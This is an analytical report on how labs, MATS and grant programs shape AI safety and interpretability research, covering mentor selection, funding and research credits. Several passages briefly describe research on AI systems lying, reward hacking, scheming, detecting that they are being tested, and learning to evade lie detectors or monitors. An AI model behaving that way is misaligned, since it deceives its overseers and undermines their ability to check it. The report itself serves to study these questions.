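For winter 2024–25, MATS handed much of the choice of mentors to outside experts, in what it calls a "chain of trust". MATS picks advisors, the advisors rate would-be mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their own projects. MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited 30, of whom 12 were available. Each advisor gave a score out of 10 to the applicants they knew about and declared any conflicts of interest. MATS generally accepted everyone who averaged 7 or more. It also took some applicants who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset biases it suspected among the advisors.

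At first MATS kept the advisors' names private so that they would give candid ratings. A commenter objected that statistics such as how many advisors had worked at a lab gave outsiders no real way to check the process. MATS later named ten of the twelve. Two of them, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, worked at frontier labs. Two others, Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, were at Apollo Research, which had grown out of MATS. All four have also been MATS mentors, so established mentors were helping to choose new ones. MATS ignored advisors' ratings of themselves, but no conflict-of-interest rule can stop advisors from preferring work like their own.

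Half of the advisors worked on some kind of interpretability, but MATS accepted only 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied (29%), compared with 31 of the 62 applicants in other areas (50%). MATS had already decided after the previous winter that interpretability was too dominant. Either the advisors did not favor their own field, or MATS's adjustments outweighed their preference.

### From application to project

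In summer 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, instead of leaving each stream to review its own. About 2,200 people applied, according to MATS (2026). A language model screened out clearly weak applications and then graded the rest. In the track for hands-on experiments, which includes most interpretability, the overall score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

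MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1.0 if their experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. If each part is out of 100, an applicant with a research score of 80 and distant experience loses 16 points overall. The rule is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it also helps applicants who already work on the mentors' topics, which is how industrial selection operates.

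About 600 of the highest-scoring applicants went on to apply to particular streams. Each stream reviewed and ranked its own applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted 63 people. Eight interpretability streams ranked 41 of their 604 applicants. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares what predicted a place on these lists. The research score adjusted for relevance had a coefficient of 0.81 for interpretability streams, compared with 0.25 for streams on controlling and overseeing AI and 0.10 for those testing dangerous capabilities. Mathematical skill had an even larger coefficient, 1.16. The adjusted score combines the quality of someone's research with its closeness to the stream, so these figures don't show how much each counted.

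Some mentors add their own tests. In summer 2026, a large group of mentors from Anthropic and other organizations, called the megastream, used a take-home test that Anthropic had designed. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that scores on this test had almost no correlation (0.05) with MATS's own score among the 87 people with results. Anthropic may have been looking for something different. But all 87 had already done well in MATS's scoring, and a correlation is hard to detect among people with similar scores.

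Fellows do not always get the mentor they wanted. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 37% joined their first-choice stream and 22% joined one they had ranked fourth or lower, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Steering is more likely in the second group, because its members took up an agenda they had not ranked near the top.

The autumn 2026 cohort ran for 10 weeks, from September 28 to December 4. According to MATS, fellows received a stipend of $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and housing, meals and travel. For the 12-week cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget for technical work to as much as $16,000. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months with continued mentoring, so a fellow can spend more than a year on one mentor's agenda. MATS accepts about 80% of extension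 applications.

Streams differ in how they choose projects. In the megastream, which MATS renamed the "Anthropic Stream" for autumn 2026, the program starts with a session where mentors pitch projects. Fellows may also pitch their own. They spend about a week trying some out, then submit their preferences. MATS's *Autumn 2026* explains that whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. A nonprofit with a single agenda doesn't necessarily give fellows more freedom than a lab employee does. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit with its own mathematical approach to explaining neural networks, mentors and fellows choose a project together, but it has to serve the center's research goals.

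### What fellows would have done otherwise

In a survey at the start of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, 24% of fellows said they would otherwise have done alignment research alone, and 13% said they would have done it with another mentor. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside the field, and 13% said they would have taken classes. At least 37% would therefore have stayed in the field, and for them the program could only have changed which questions they studied or how well they studied them. The survey did not ask about topics, so it can't show whether that happened.

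MATS already has the data for a better test. It could compare later papers by people who got a place with those by the 63 people on the 2026 waiting list who did not. The two groups should be fairly similar, since streams thought well of both. Chance also plays a large part in admission, because information from applications has explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate their fellows. Comparing people just above and below the cutoff of about 600 would work less well, because streams ranked almost nobody who only just passed it.

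### A shrinking share for interpretability

In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' final presentations featured interpretability. The organizers then planned, among other changes, to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance", and interpretability's share has roughly halved since.

| Cohort | What the figure measures | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Final presentations | 52% |
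| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | Fellows' research, as planned | 35% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows, by their mentor's field | 23% |
| Summer 2026 | Streams doing hands-on experiments | 24% (8 of 34) |

The summer 2026 figure leaves out Nanda's stream, which selects fellows separately, and three streams that dropped out. Including Nanda's stream would make it 9 of 35, or 26%. The figure would be lower as a share of all streams, including those on policy and theory. It could be higher as a share of fellows, since Nanda takes about eight and many mentors take two or three.

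MATS made this decision in the first half of 2024, well before Google DeepMind announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability. The timing is evidence that the organizers were following their own view of what the field needed. They were not responding to low demand either. Interpretability was still the most popular area among prospective mentors and applicants when they planned the cut, according to a reply to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

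### Lab mentors and lab jobs

MATS doesn't seem to publish how many of its 100 or so mentors work at frontier labs, but older figures allow a rough estimate. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated each fellow's commitment to reducing risks from AI. In the discussion of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a member of the MATS team reported that 27% of the fellows rated 6 out of 10 or higher had a mentor at a lab, compared with 63% of those rated lower. Since 85% of fellows were in the higher group, about a third of all fellows must have had a mentor at a lab.

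Lab researchers may make up a higher proportion of mentors in interpretability. MATS's *AI Interpretability*, an undated page from about 2024 or 2025, begins by listing six mentors. Two worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. The others were at Apollo Research, the nonprofit FAR AI, and a program run by Harvard and the Japanese company NTT.

Any such count depends on how it treats people with two jobs. Roger Grosse, one of the professors who received money from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, now mentors in interpretability. His MATS page, *Roger Grosse*, lists his organization as Anthropic and his title as associate professor. Mentorship programs can also share mentors. Nina Panickssery of Anthropic, for example, has mentored in both MATS and another program, SPAR.

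The same discussion turned to careers, because the three organizations that fellows most wanted to see at a career fair were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter, suspected that people want to work at labs because they like the labs' research, but also choose that research because they want to work at labs. Akash added that fellows' interests resulted from how MATS selected mentors and fellows, which MATS could change.

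Nanda replied that he was "obviously pretty biased" as a Google DeepMind employee, but found the fellows' preferences for lab jobs reasonable. Nearly half of the cohort worked on interpretability, and he wrote that the main places to do mechanistic interpretability outside the labs were Apollo and various academic groups. Some alignment research also required direct access to the labs' best models. If he was right, fellows could have wanted lab jobs because of the work available there, even if their mentors had not steered them.

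Commenters also disagreed about the commitment ratings, which averaged 7.3 for fellows with lab mentors and 8.0 for fellows with other mentors. The MATS team member suggested that lab mentors were probably stricter judges and also had more fellows with weaker commitment. Another commenter thought the second explanation much more likely. The second explanation would fit the idea that lab mentors attract people who are partly after a lab career, but it would not show whether those people changed topic to get one.

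### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda has mentored far more people than most. In August 2025, he said he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, along with 15 papers at leading conferences. By summer 2026, he had worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. In 2025, he counted seven alumni at frontier labs, about one in seven of those he had mentored by then. Others went into government, including Joseph Bloom, who now heads the model transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

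Applicants have 12 to 20 hours for their trial problem and up to two more to write a summary for Nanda. His ideal application "teaches me something new". He looks for a clear hypothesis with evidence for and against it, and prefers a small, rigorous claim to a bold one. The best applicants enter a paid five-week online phase. They spend the first three weeks learning and trying small projects, and the last two on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda mostly uses the sprint to decide who goes on to the 12-week program, where each pair writes a paper and meets him for an hour and a half a week.

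Nanda's separate selection process finds people whom MATS's central scoring would have turned away. In 2026, 14 of his trainees had failed the second stage of MATS's review, but 57% of them still earned a place on a stream's list, mostly through his process. Of 118 other people whom MATS had advanced outside the normal route, 11% earned a place. His stream makes the cohort more varied in background, but entry to it depends heavily on one person's judgment of what good research looks like.

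That judgment has changed a good deal over the years.

| When | What Nanda encouraged | What he discouraged or played down |
|---|---|---|
| About 2024–25 | Reverse engineering the algorithms inside a model; deep, rigorous understanding, even of very narrow questions | Overclaiming; reading and theorizing without running experiments |
| August 2025 | "Model biology", the study of a model's high-level traits; applied interpretability that beats simpler methods | Complete reverse engineering; SAEs where something simpler would do; basic science, unless it met a higher bar |
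| Summer 2026 | Any tractable problem that stands between today's models and safe advanced AI, by whatever method works | Nothing by name, but a problem needs a link to that goal and has to be tractable on today's models |

At the time of the earliest page, the study of a model's internals defined Nanda's stream. By 2026, a fellow could spend the whole program reading and editing a model's written reasoning without looking inside the model. Someone who wanted to reverse engineer a small network for its own sake would have fitted Nanda's description well in 2024 but badly in 2026. The change probably altered the mix of research in his stream by attracting different people, even if no individual changed their mind.

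Nanda is open about this. On the older page he listed "shared research taste" among his criteria, though he advised applicants not to try to optimize for it. In 2025 he told applicants that his interests had shifted but that he still welcomed surprising ideas. He also said his role as a supervisor was "to lend you my research taste and bootstrap your own". By taste he means the skill of picking good problems and knowing when to abandon one. He accepts many newcomers, and his taste may be the first they learn from. This is steering in the sense used here, but any good doctoral supervisor does the same, and it would be strange to want mentors to keep their views about which problems matter to themselves. The greater concern is that so many newcomers learn from the same person.

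### A former fellow who became a mentor

Arthur Conmy was a MATS fellow before working for Nanda at Google DeepMind, where he led the applied interpretability team. He now works at Anthropic and has his own stream, which tests interpretability techniques on safety problems and compares them with simpler baselines. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda does not take, so they can still find a place in a stream with a similar outlook.

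Conmy's case is also limited evidence on whether mentors pass on their employer's agenda or their own. At Google DeepMind, he wanted projects that would scale up interpretability or show that it helped with practical safety tasks. At Anthropic, he still asks for people who want to make interpretability useful, although he has added reasoning models and strange behavior "in the wild" to his topics. So far, he seems to have kept his agenda when he changed labs. If that is common, a fellow's topic will depend more on who the mentor is than on which company employs them.

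### Streams led from outside the labs

Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at UC Berkeley, runs a stream with two colleagues from Transluce, the nonprofit lab he founded. Transluce builds systems that use AI to do much of the work of analyzing other AI. Fellows might build tools that search large collections of AI agent transcripts, or make language models judge those transcripts more reliably. They use the tools to study problems such as sycophancy and reward hacking, where a model games its objective instead of doing the task. The mentors look for strong software engineers and don't require machine learning experience. According to MATS's *Transluce*, each fellow gets more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week, and the mentors talk through project ideas with them.

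This agenda is quite far from the SAEs and attribution graphs that many interpretability researchers use, but it overlaps with what Nanda now encourages, since both allow black-box methods. Transluce also has closer ties to the labs than readers might expect of an outside group, since one of the stream's three mentors, Neil Chowdhury, previously worked on safety at OpenAI.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI offered fellows a stream that overlapped less with other streams. It studied how networks learn to plan, often in games, with the long-term aim of identifying a network's goals. One resulting paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network trained on a box-pushing puzzle represents its plan internally, and that this plan predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. MATS lists the paper among the related research from its summer 2024 cohort. Garriga-Alonso's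 stream was one of the three that dropped out of the summer 2026 program. A narrow line of research like this one can disappear from a program when a single mentor leaves.

Sharkey's stream at Apollo Research, a nonprofit, gave fellows the most say over their projects. He asked applicants to propose their own because he thought people work best on something they have chosen themselves. He also offered a long list of ideas, and guessed that using one of them would neither help nor hurt an application. One idea was to apply SAEs and similar methods to an image network such as InceptionV1. He wrote that this would help complete the project that Olah, a lab founder, had begun in the Distill articles.

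Ideas also reached the labs from outside. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which later seemed to be the labs' favorite method, owed a good deal to a MATS stream led by Sharkey, who worked outside the labs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, came out of an earlier round of that stream in September 2023 and helped start the wave of work on SAEs in language models. Anthropic published similar work the same year, and Sharkey credited both groups with the progress that made him willing to supervise more applied projects. Nanda's fellows then wrote several papers on SAEs, which introduced a training method called BatchTopK and a way to measure how well SAEs separate similar concepts.

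### Organizations founded by alumni

About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, according to MATS, and alumni have started more than 30 initiatives. Three of these initiatives work on interpretability or began with it.

Hobbhahn was a MATS fellow in winter 2022–23 and published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability before he co-founded Apollo Research. In MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders have to know and trust each other and MATS let them follow each other's research without committing to anything. In this account, his peers mattered more to the new organization than his mentor did.

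Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, was in the program at about the same time, in a stream on deceptive AI. While there, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped organize two conferences that led to an agenda called developmental interpretability. It studies how a model's structure forms during training, using a mathematical theory called singular learning theory, rather than taking apart a finished model. This is the clearest case of a MATS fellow leaving with a research agenda that did not come from a mentor's list.

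Hobbhahn and Hoogland had the same mentor, Evan Hubinger, who was at the nonprofit MIRI in summer 2022 and then moved to Anthropic. His tie to a lab evidently did not keep either of them from setting up an independent organization. But both took part when MATS was small and the field was young, and MATS chose to feature them on a page of success stories. The page also has accounts by three alumni who went on to Anthropic, two of whom Hubinger had also mentored.

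According to MATS, a fellow from summer 2024 co-founded Decode Research, which focuses on building interpretability tools. Such an organization can be fully independent and still make existing methods more dominant, because better tools make those methods easier to use. Counting new organizations therefore overstates the number of new research agendas.

At least one alumni organization, Apollo, has gained a say in MATS. Apollo's Sharkey and Hobbhahn became mentors and then advisors on the choice of other mentors, giving Apollo as many of the named advisors as Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

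### Extending an agenda or starting one

In early 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts about the kinds of people AI safety needed. From the answers, they identified three types of people. "Connectors" develop new ideas that link theory and experiment, "iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects.

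Almost everyone wanted iterators. Safety teams at frontier labs had long lists of experiments to run and needed people to run them. Small organizations had little use for more connectors, since most such organizations existed to pursue one connector's vision. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals on a few established directions, such as the topics in Open Philanthropy's calls and the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new ones. Academics valued connectors more than labs or small organizations did.

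The funders' answer matters most for the variety of research. A researcher who leaves MATS with an unfamiliar idea and applies for a grant may find that the funder would rather support a MATS mentor's existing agenda. The program and the calls for proposals then reinforce each other, without anyone at a lab asking for it. The interviewers reported these views as a consensus without naming who held them, so readers cannot tell how many funders shared them.

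One commenter on the study objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The authors agreed that they had "deliberately refrained from commenting much" on the people needed to found new organizations. The study measured demand from employers and funders, who mostly want help with what they already do and might have given the same answers even if the field needed new agendas.

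Another commenter argued that each extra person adds less once a direction is crowded. The commenter's example was that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably solved most of the easy problems. An author replied that interviewees often asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors, and that each of their agendas could absorb more than 100 iterators if there were enough managers. The author agreed that adding more of the same talent has diminishing returns, and favored mixed teams over adding only iterators. By the numbers in that reply, connectors, who find new directions, would make up only about 2 or 3% of new people.

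A member of Anthropic's interpretability team also disagreed with part of the study. The commenter wrote that the team's most important opening at the time was for managers and that one of its main papers would have been impossible without research engineers. The authors saw no conflict, since they counted research engineers as iterators. They estimated that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more iterators, and neither they nor the commenter mentioned a shortage of new ideas.

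The three types do not correspond exactly to the distinction between extending an agenda and starting one. The study gives Olah and Nanda as examples of iterators, but Olah started the Circuits program that shaped Open Philanthropy's first call. People can begin by running experiments on someone else's questions and later find their own, and the extension phase gives fellows time to do so. In autumn 2026 MATS also added a track for people who want to found organizations or build up the field. For most fellows, though, the program still begins with a mentor's agenda, and employers or funders may want more of the same work afterward.

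## Grants paid for by AI developers, from 2023

The labs have mostly supported MATS with their employees' time. Since 2023, AI developers have also paid for outside research, both through their own programs and through funds they share with governments and philanthropists. They give part of this support in cash and the rest in kind, mainly as credits for cloud computing or their own products.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

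In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million for outside research on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team was working on. Under the program, called *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

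Schmidt may have been the larger donor. According to *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organizations. That would put OpenAI's share at $5 million or less. But OpenAI ran the program, and the list of topics closely matched its team's work. The first topic on the list was weak-to-strong generalization, the study of what happens when a weak supervisor trains a stronger model. The Superalignment team was already testing this by using small models to supervise larger ones.

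Interpretability came second. OpenAI asked, "How can we understand model internals?" and whether researchers could use the answer to "build an AI lie detector". A lie detector could help with OpenAI's own example of the control problem, in which a superhuman model writes a million lines of complicated code and people can't reliably judge whether it is safe to run. They could ask the model, but it might lie. If its activations showed whether it believed its own answer, people could catch the lie without understanding the code. They would still miss cases where the model believed a wrong answer.

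Olah's 2021 call for proposals had required projects to translate a network's parameters into understandable algorithms. OpenAI instead specified what the research should be used for and left the method open, so a probe that detected lies without explaining them would have been a good fit. OpenAI did this about two years before Google DeepMind announced its shift to pragmatic interpretability.

OpenAI did not require Fast Grant applicants to have any experience with alignment and was "actively looking" for people who would be working on it for the first time. The professors who won interpretability grants from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call already had established research programs. Newcomers who won Fast Grants were more likely than those professors to have worked on something else without the funding, so the Fast Grants were more likely to have steered what their recipients studied.

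### After OpenAI disbanded the team

The application deadline was February 18, 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*, and OpenAI had promised to reply within four weeks. In May, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Most of a one-year student fellowship that began that spring would have taken place after the team that asked for the work was gone.

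OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of recipients or an account of what the grants produced, so it is impossible to compare the recipients' research before and after, which can be done for the 2021 grants. There is no sign of a second round, but also no evidence that OpenAI canceled any award. The recipients clearly lost a group inside the company that had chosen the topics, could judge the results and might have argued for renewing the money. This is a nuisance for an established professor with several funders, but a newcomer who had just spent a year learning the field might have had to leave it.

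OpenAI kept working on interpretability. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists an interpretability group among OpenAI's safety teams, but finds no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. Outside researchers who wanted to continue in 2025 therefore had no published list of OpenAI's priorities. That was bad for anyone hoping for more OpenAI funding, but it also made it harder for OpenAI to steer outside research.

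Other funders continued to seek research on lie detection. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put it at the top of its interpretability topics in 2025, and Schmidt Sciences built its 2026 pilot around deceptive behavior. A researcher who began this work with a Fast Grant could have applied to both. Relying on one company is risky mainly when no other funder wants the same work. But these three funders are less independent of one another than they look, because money from Eric Schmidt or his organizations supported all three programs.

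### The AI Safety Fund

A pooled fund is one way to avoid depending on a single company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has had one since October 2023. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it totals more than $10 million, contributed by the four companies, three foundations (including Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

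The fund has made two rounds of grants, and neither seems to have covered interpretability. It began in April 2024, emphasizing independent tests of frontier models' capabilities and risks. For the second round, it sought proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals and awarded over $5 million in total. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund had also helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses.

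One of the 11 winners was Apollo Research, which had compiled the review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability for Schmidt Sciences. The fund paid Apollo to build "black box" monitors, which look for scheming in what an AI agent does and writes, without access to its activations. Apollo may well have wanted to build these anyway, but an organization that can study either a model's internals or its behavior has a reason to propose whichever kind of work funders are requesting.

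Four competitors may find it easiest to agree on tests they can all use and on dangers that would embarrass all of them. They may also have thought that their own teams and the foundations were already spending enough on interpretability. The Forum has not explained the choice, but its example suggests that pooling money can narrow the range of topics to what all the sponsors want.

Meridian, an outside body, ran the fund at first, and the Forum described the fund's administration as independent. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The companies' own association now manages a fund meant partly to support independent evaluation of their models. When the Forum announced the 2025 winners, it mentioned a "rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

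### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

UK AISI's Alignment Project channels company support to researchers through a government body. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed it from the start. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when total funding rose from about £15 million to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million increase.

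UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, which is about 7% of all applications and almost 60% of those shortlisted.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), researchers at the institute, called research sponsors, reviewed short first-stage applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for about three weeks on a full proposal. A panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. The institute kept sponsors off the panel so that they could not argue for proposals they had helped improve.

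This rule guards against favoritism in the last round, but by then UK AISI had turned down about seven in eight applications, largely on its own researchers' reviews. Applicants therefore depended more on the judgment of the institute's staff than on the independent panel's. UK AISI is not a company, but it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its *The Alignment Project*.

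During the three weeks of revision, sponsors could also steer projects by advising on their scope, aims and methods, and applicants about to face the panel had a strong reason to listen. Few other funders have a record of the same project before and after their advice, but the institute should have both the first-stage application and the full proposal for every shortlisted project. It could measure the effect of the advice by asking readers who did not know which version came first to judge which was closer to its published priorities. This would miss any changes that applicants made before they applied.

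### Did OpenAI's money affect the choice?

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not "influence the existing process" and only increases the number of vetted projects that the fund can support. This is believable because applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI's announcement, so nobody could have written a proposal to please OpenAI as a known backer of the fund.

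OpenAI's money let the fund go further down its list. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. At that average, OpenAI's share paid for about 12 projects, and the original £15 million would have covered only about 33. OpenAI's grant therefore probably changed what some people worked on, but UK AISI chose those people.

Other funders could take a more direct role. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each member of the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that the research program of one backer, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, had chosen four Canadian researchers' projects to fund, including two at Amii that received $165,000 each for the first year. OpenAI's assurance covers only its own money, and UK AISI has not published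 whether Anthropic, a backer from the start, scored any proposals or paid for particular ones.

People with ties to the labs also advise the project. UK AISI asks its outside advisors to guide the project's "direction and research focus". They include Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another advisor, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. The published rules do not give advisors a vote on applications, and reviewers had to take conflicts of interest into account. Advisors can still affect the results by helping decide which subjects go on the list.

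Through the Fast Grants in 2023, OpenAI asked outsiders to help with its own team's agenda. In 2026 it instead argued that labs are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while outsiders should explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". It particularly wanted research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. If OpenAI acts on this argument, its money will make the field more varied. But the argument also serves a lab's interests, because it leaves the study of the most capable models mostly to the people who built them.

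OpenAI's $7.5 million was small for a company of its size. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and the grant was less than a thousandth of 1% of that. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million "a rounding error" beside the money going into AI development. The $7.5 million still matters to outside researchers, since it is roughly half of what Open Philanthropy awarded through its 2021 call.

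Government funding has not been permanent either. When the UK government published *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* in February 2026, a second round was due that summer. UK AISI later wrote that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Anyone who had prepared for the second round would have faced much the same problem as a Fast Grants recipient seeking renewal.

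### How much of it is interpretability

When the project began, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the project would fund research into alignment, control and interpretability. But interpretability was only one of about a dozen areas on the institute's list of priorities, which also included cryptography, economic theory and cognitive science. The institute explained in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Interpretability was already popular, so this policy should have favored other subjects.

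UK AISI did not break the 60 grants down by field when it announced them, so interpretability's share is unclear. It named mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields, and none of the three projects it described in detail is mainly about interpretability. LawZero is designing a system whose reasoning people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying incentives and the design of AI memory. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results. Ganguli was also one of the six interpretability researchers on the later list of winners from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, so classifying grants by what their recipients are known for would give the wrong count.

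A fourth project is closer to the British institute's interpretability list. According to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026), Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping received two years of funding to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. The list includes the problem of detecting and preventing this awareness, and it cites earlier work by Abdelnabi. The grant probably let the group do more of what it already did. Such grants could still be a form of industrial selection, with a government as the sponsor, if they mostly go to people whose work the list cites.

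The list, UK AISI's *Interpretability*, has four parts and prominently cites labs' papers. It cites three Anthropic papers, published between 2023 and 2025, for costly methods that might give much more insight into models. It asks for cheaper ways to train SAEs and for tests of whether they would work on models with superhuman abilities, for example in chess. It also acknowledges known faults in these methods. As with Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, applicants could criticize Anthropic's approach, but that approach remained the main reference point.

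The questions on lie detection go deeper than OpenAI's short one from 2023. One is whether a detector has found what the model believes, or only what the model thinks the user believes. A probe trained on well-known facts could detect the second instead of the first, because the two usually agree, and it would then fail exactly when the model was deceiving someone. Another is whether training a model against a lie detector would make the model honest or teach it to lie in ways the detector misses.

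UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* welcomes ideas outside its own list and suggests looking at lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for more. This sends applicants who need ideas to two of the frontier labs. The institute explains that some areas on its own list are more detailed because it or its collaborators had worked on them.

### What research credits can and can't buy

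Credits give a researcher less freedom than the same amount of cash. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The credits can be spent only on Tinker, the lab's service for fine-tuning AI models (training them further on new examples), so a researcher can't use them to pay a student or hire a programmer.

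Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics that suit the company's product. It proposes fine-tuning models to be better at defending computer systems than at attacking them, building safeguards that survive further training, and using hostile fine-tuning to find a model's hidden abilities. These are reasonable questions for a company that had just released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Researchers answer them by fine-tuning, though, so someone who wanted to understand a model without changing it would have little use for the offer.

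Interpretability research could help with one of the topics Thinking Machines lists, though interpretability is not a separate topic. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Thinking Machines wants to know what mechanisms cause this. An interpretability researcher could fine-tune several copies of a model and compare their activations with those of the original. The credits would pay for the training, but the analysis might need computing resources from another source.

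Credits for a closed model are much less useful for interpretability. The developer keeps the parameters on its own computers, and customers reach the model through an interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer. To train a probe on 1,000 prompts, a researcher might need 4,000 activations for each, or 4 million numbers in all. An ordinary laptop can handle that, but the interface doesn't return activations, so credits can't buy them. SAEs and attribution graphs also need activations, and attribution graphs require replacing parts of the model as well.

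Such credits can still pay for work around an interpretability project. A closed model can write test prompts, suggest labels for the features an SAE has found in an open model, grade answers, or power an agent that runs the experiments. UK AISI's list includes "interpretability agents" that would find odd behavior in a model and work out its cause. The credits would pay for the agent, but the researcher would still need access to the internals of the model being studied.

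Cloud credits pay for rented computers on which a researcher can run any open-weight model. The Alignment Project offers grantees both cloud computing, mainly from Amazon Web Services, and API credits. Cloud computing suits research on activations, while API credits suit tests of how a commercial model behaves. A lab that gives only API credits therefore makes research on behavior cheaper than research on internals, even if it doesn't intend to. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all given MATS credits, but how useful these are to an interpretability fellow depends on which kind they were.

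Credits can also keep a project on one company's models after the free supply runs out. By then the researcher has written code for that service and collected results from its models, so switching could mean repeating the experiments. A researcher using an open-weight model can change computing providers and keep the same model.

### Who sets the terms

| Program | Who wrote the topics | Who picked the winners | Rules on publication |
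|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI | OpenAI, apparently | The team reportedly promised that results would be public |
| AI Safety Fund | The fund | Reviewers the fund has not named | None in the fund's announcements |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI, with its collaborators | UK AISI's researchers, then a panel and a board; funders could add their own scores | Case by case, depending on who pays |

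The promise about the Fast Grants is weaker than a contract term. It comes from Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. None of the three programs has published a general guarantee that a sponsor can't delay a paper. When applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether they would need approval to publish, UK AISI advised them to check with the funder before sharing results. It added that projects backed by venture capital might have to consider commercial secrets.

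Grantees in the Alignment Project own what they develop, but they must let the project use it free of charge and allow others to do the same. The project usually pays monthly, after the work is done, and ties payment to milestone reports. These payment terms give the funders more control than Open Philanthropy had over its 2021 grants, and make it harder for grantees to drop a plan halfway through for a better idea, whoever suggested the original topic.

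OpenAI's role in grantmaking changed greatly between 2023 and 2026. It wrote the topics for the Fast Grants and ran the program, although it may have supplied only half the money. It gave at least 50% more to the Alignment Project, but says it did not help choose the recipients. OpenAI still chooses some people itself, through the Safety Fellowship it now has.

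## Fellowships run by the labs, from 2025

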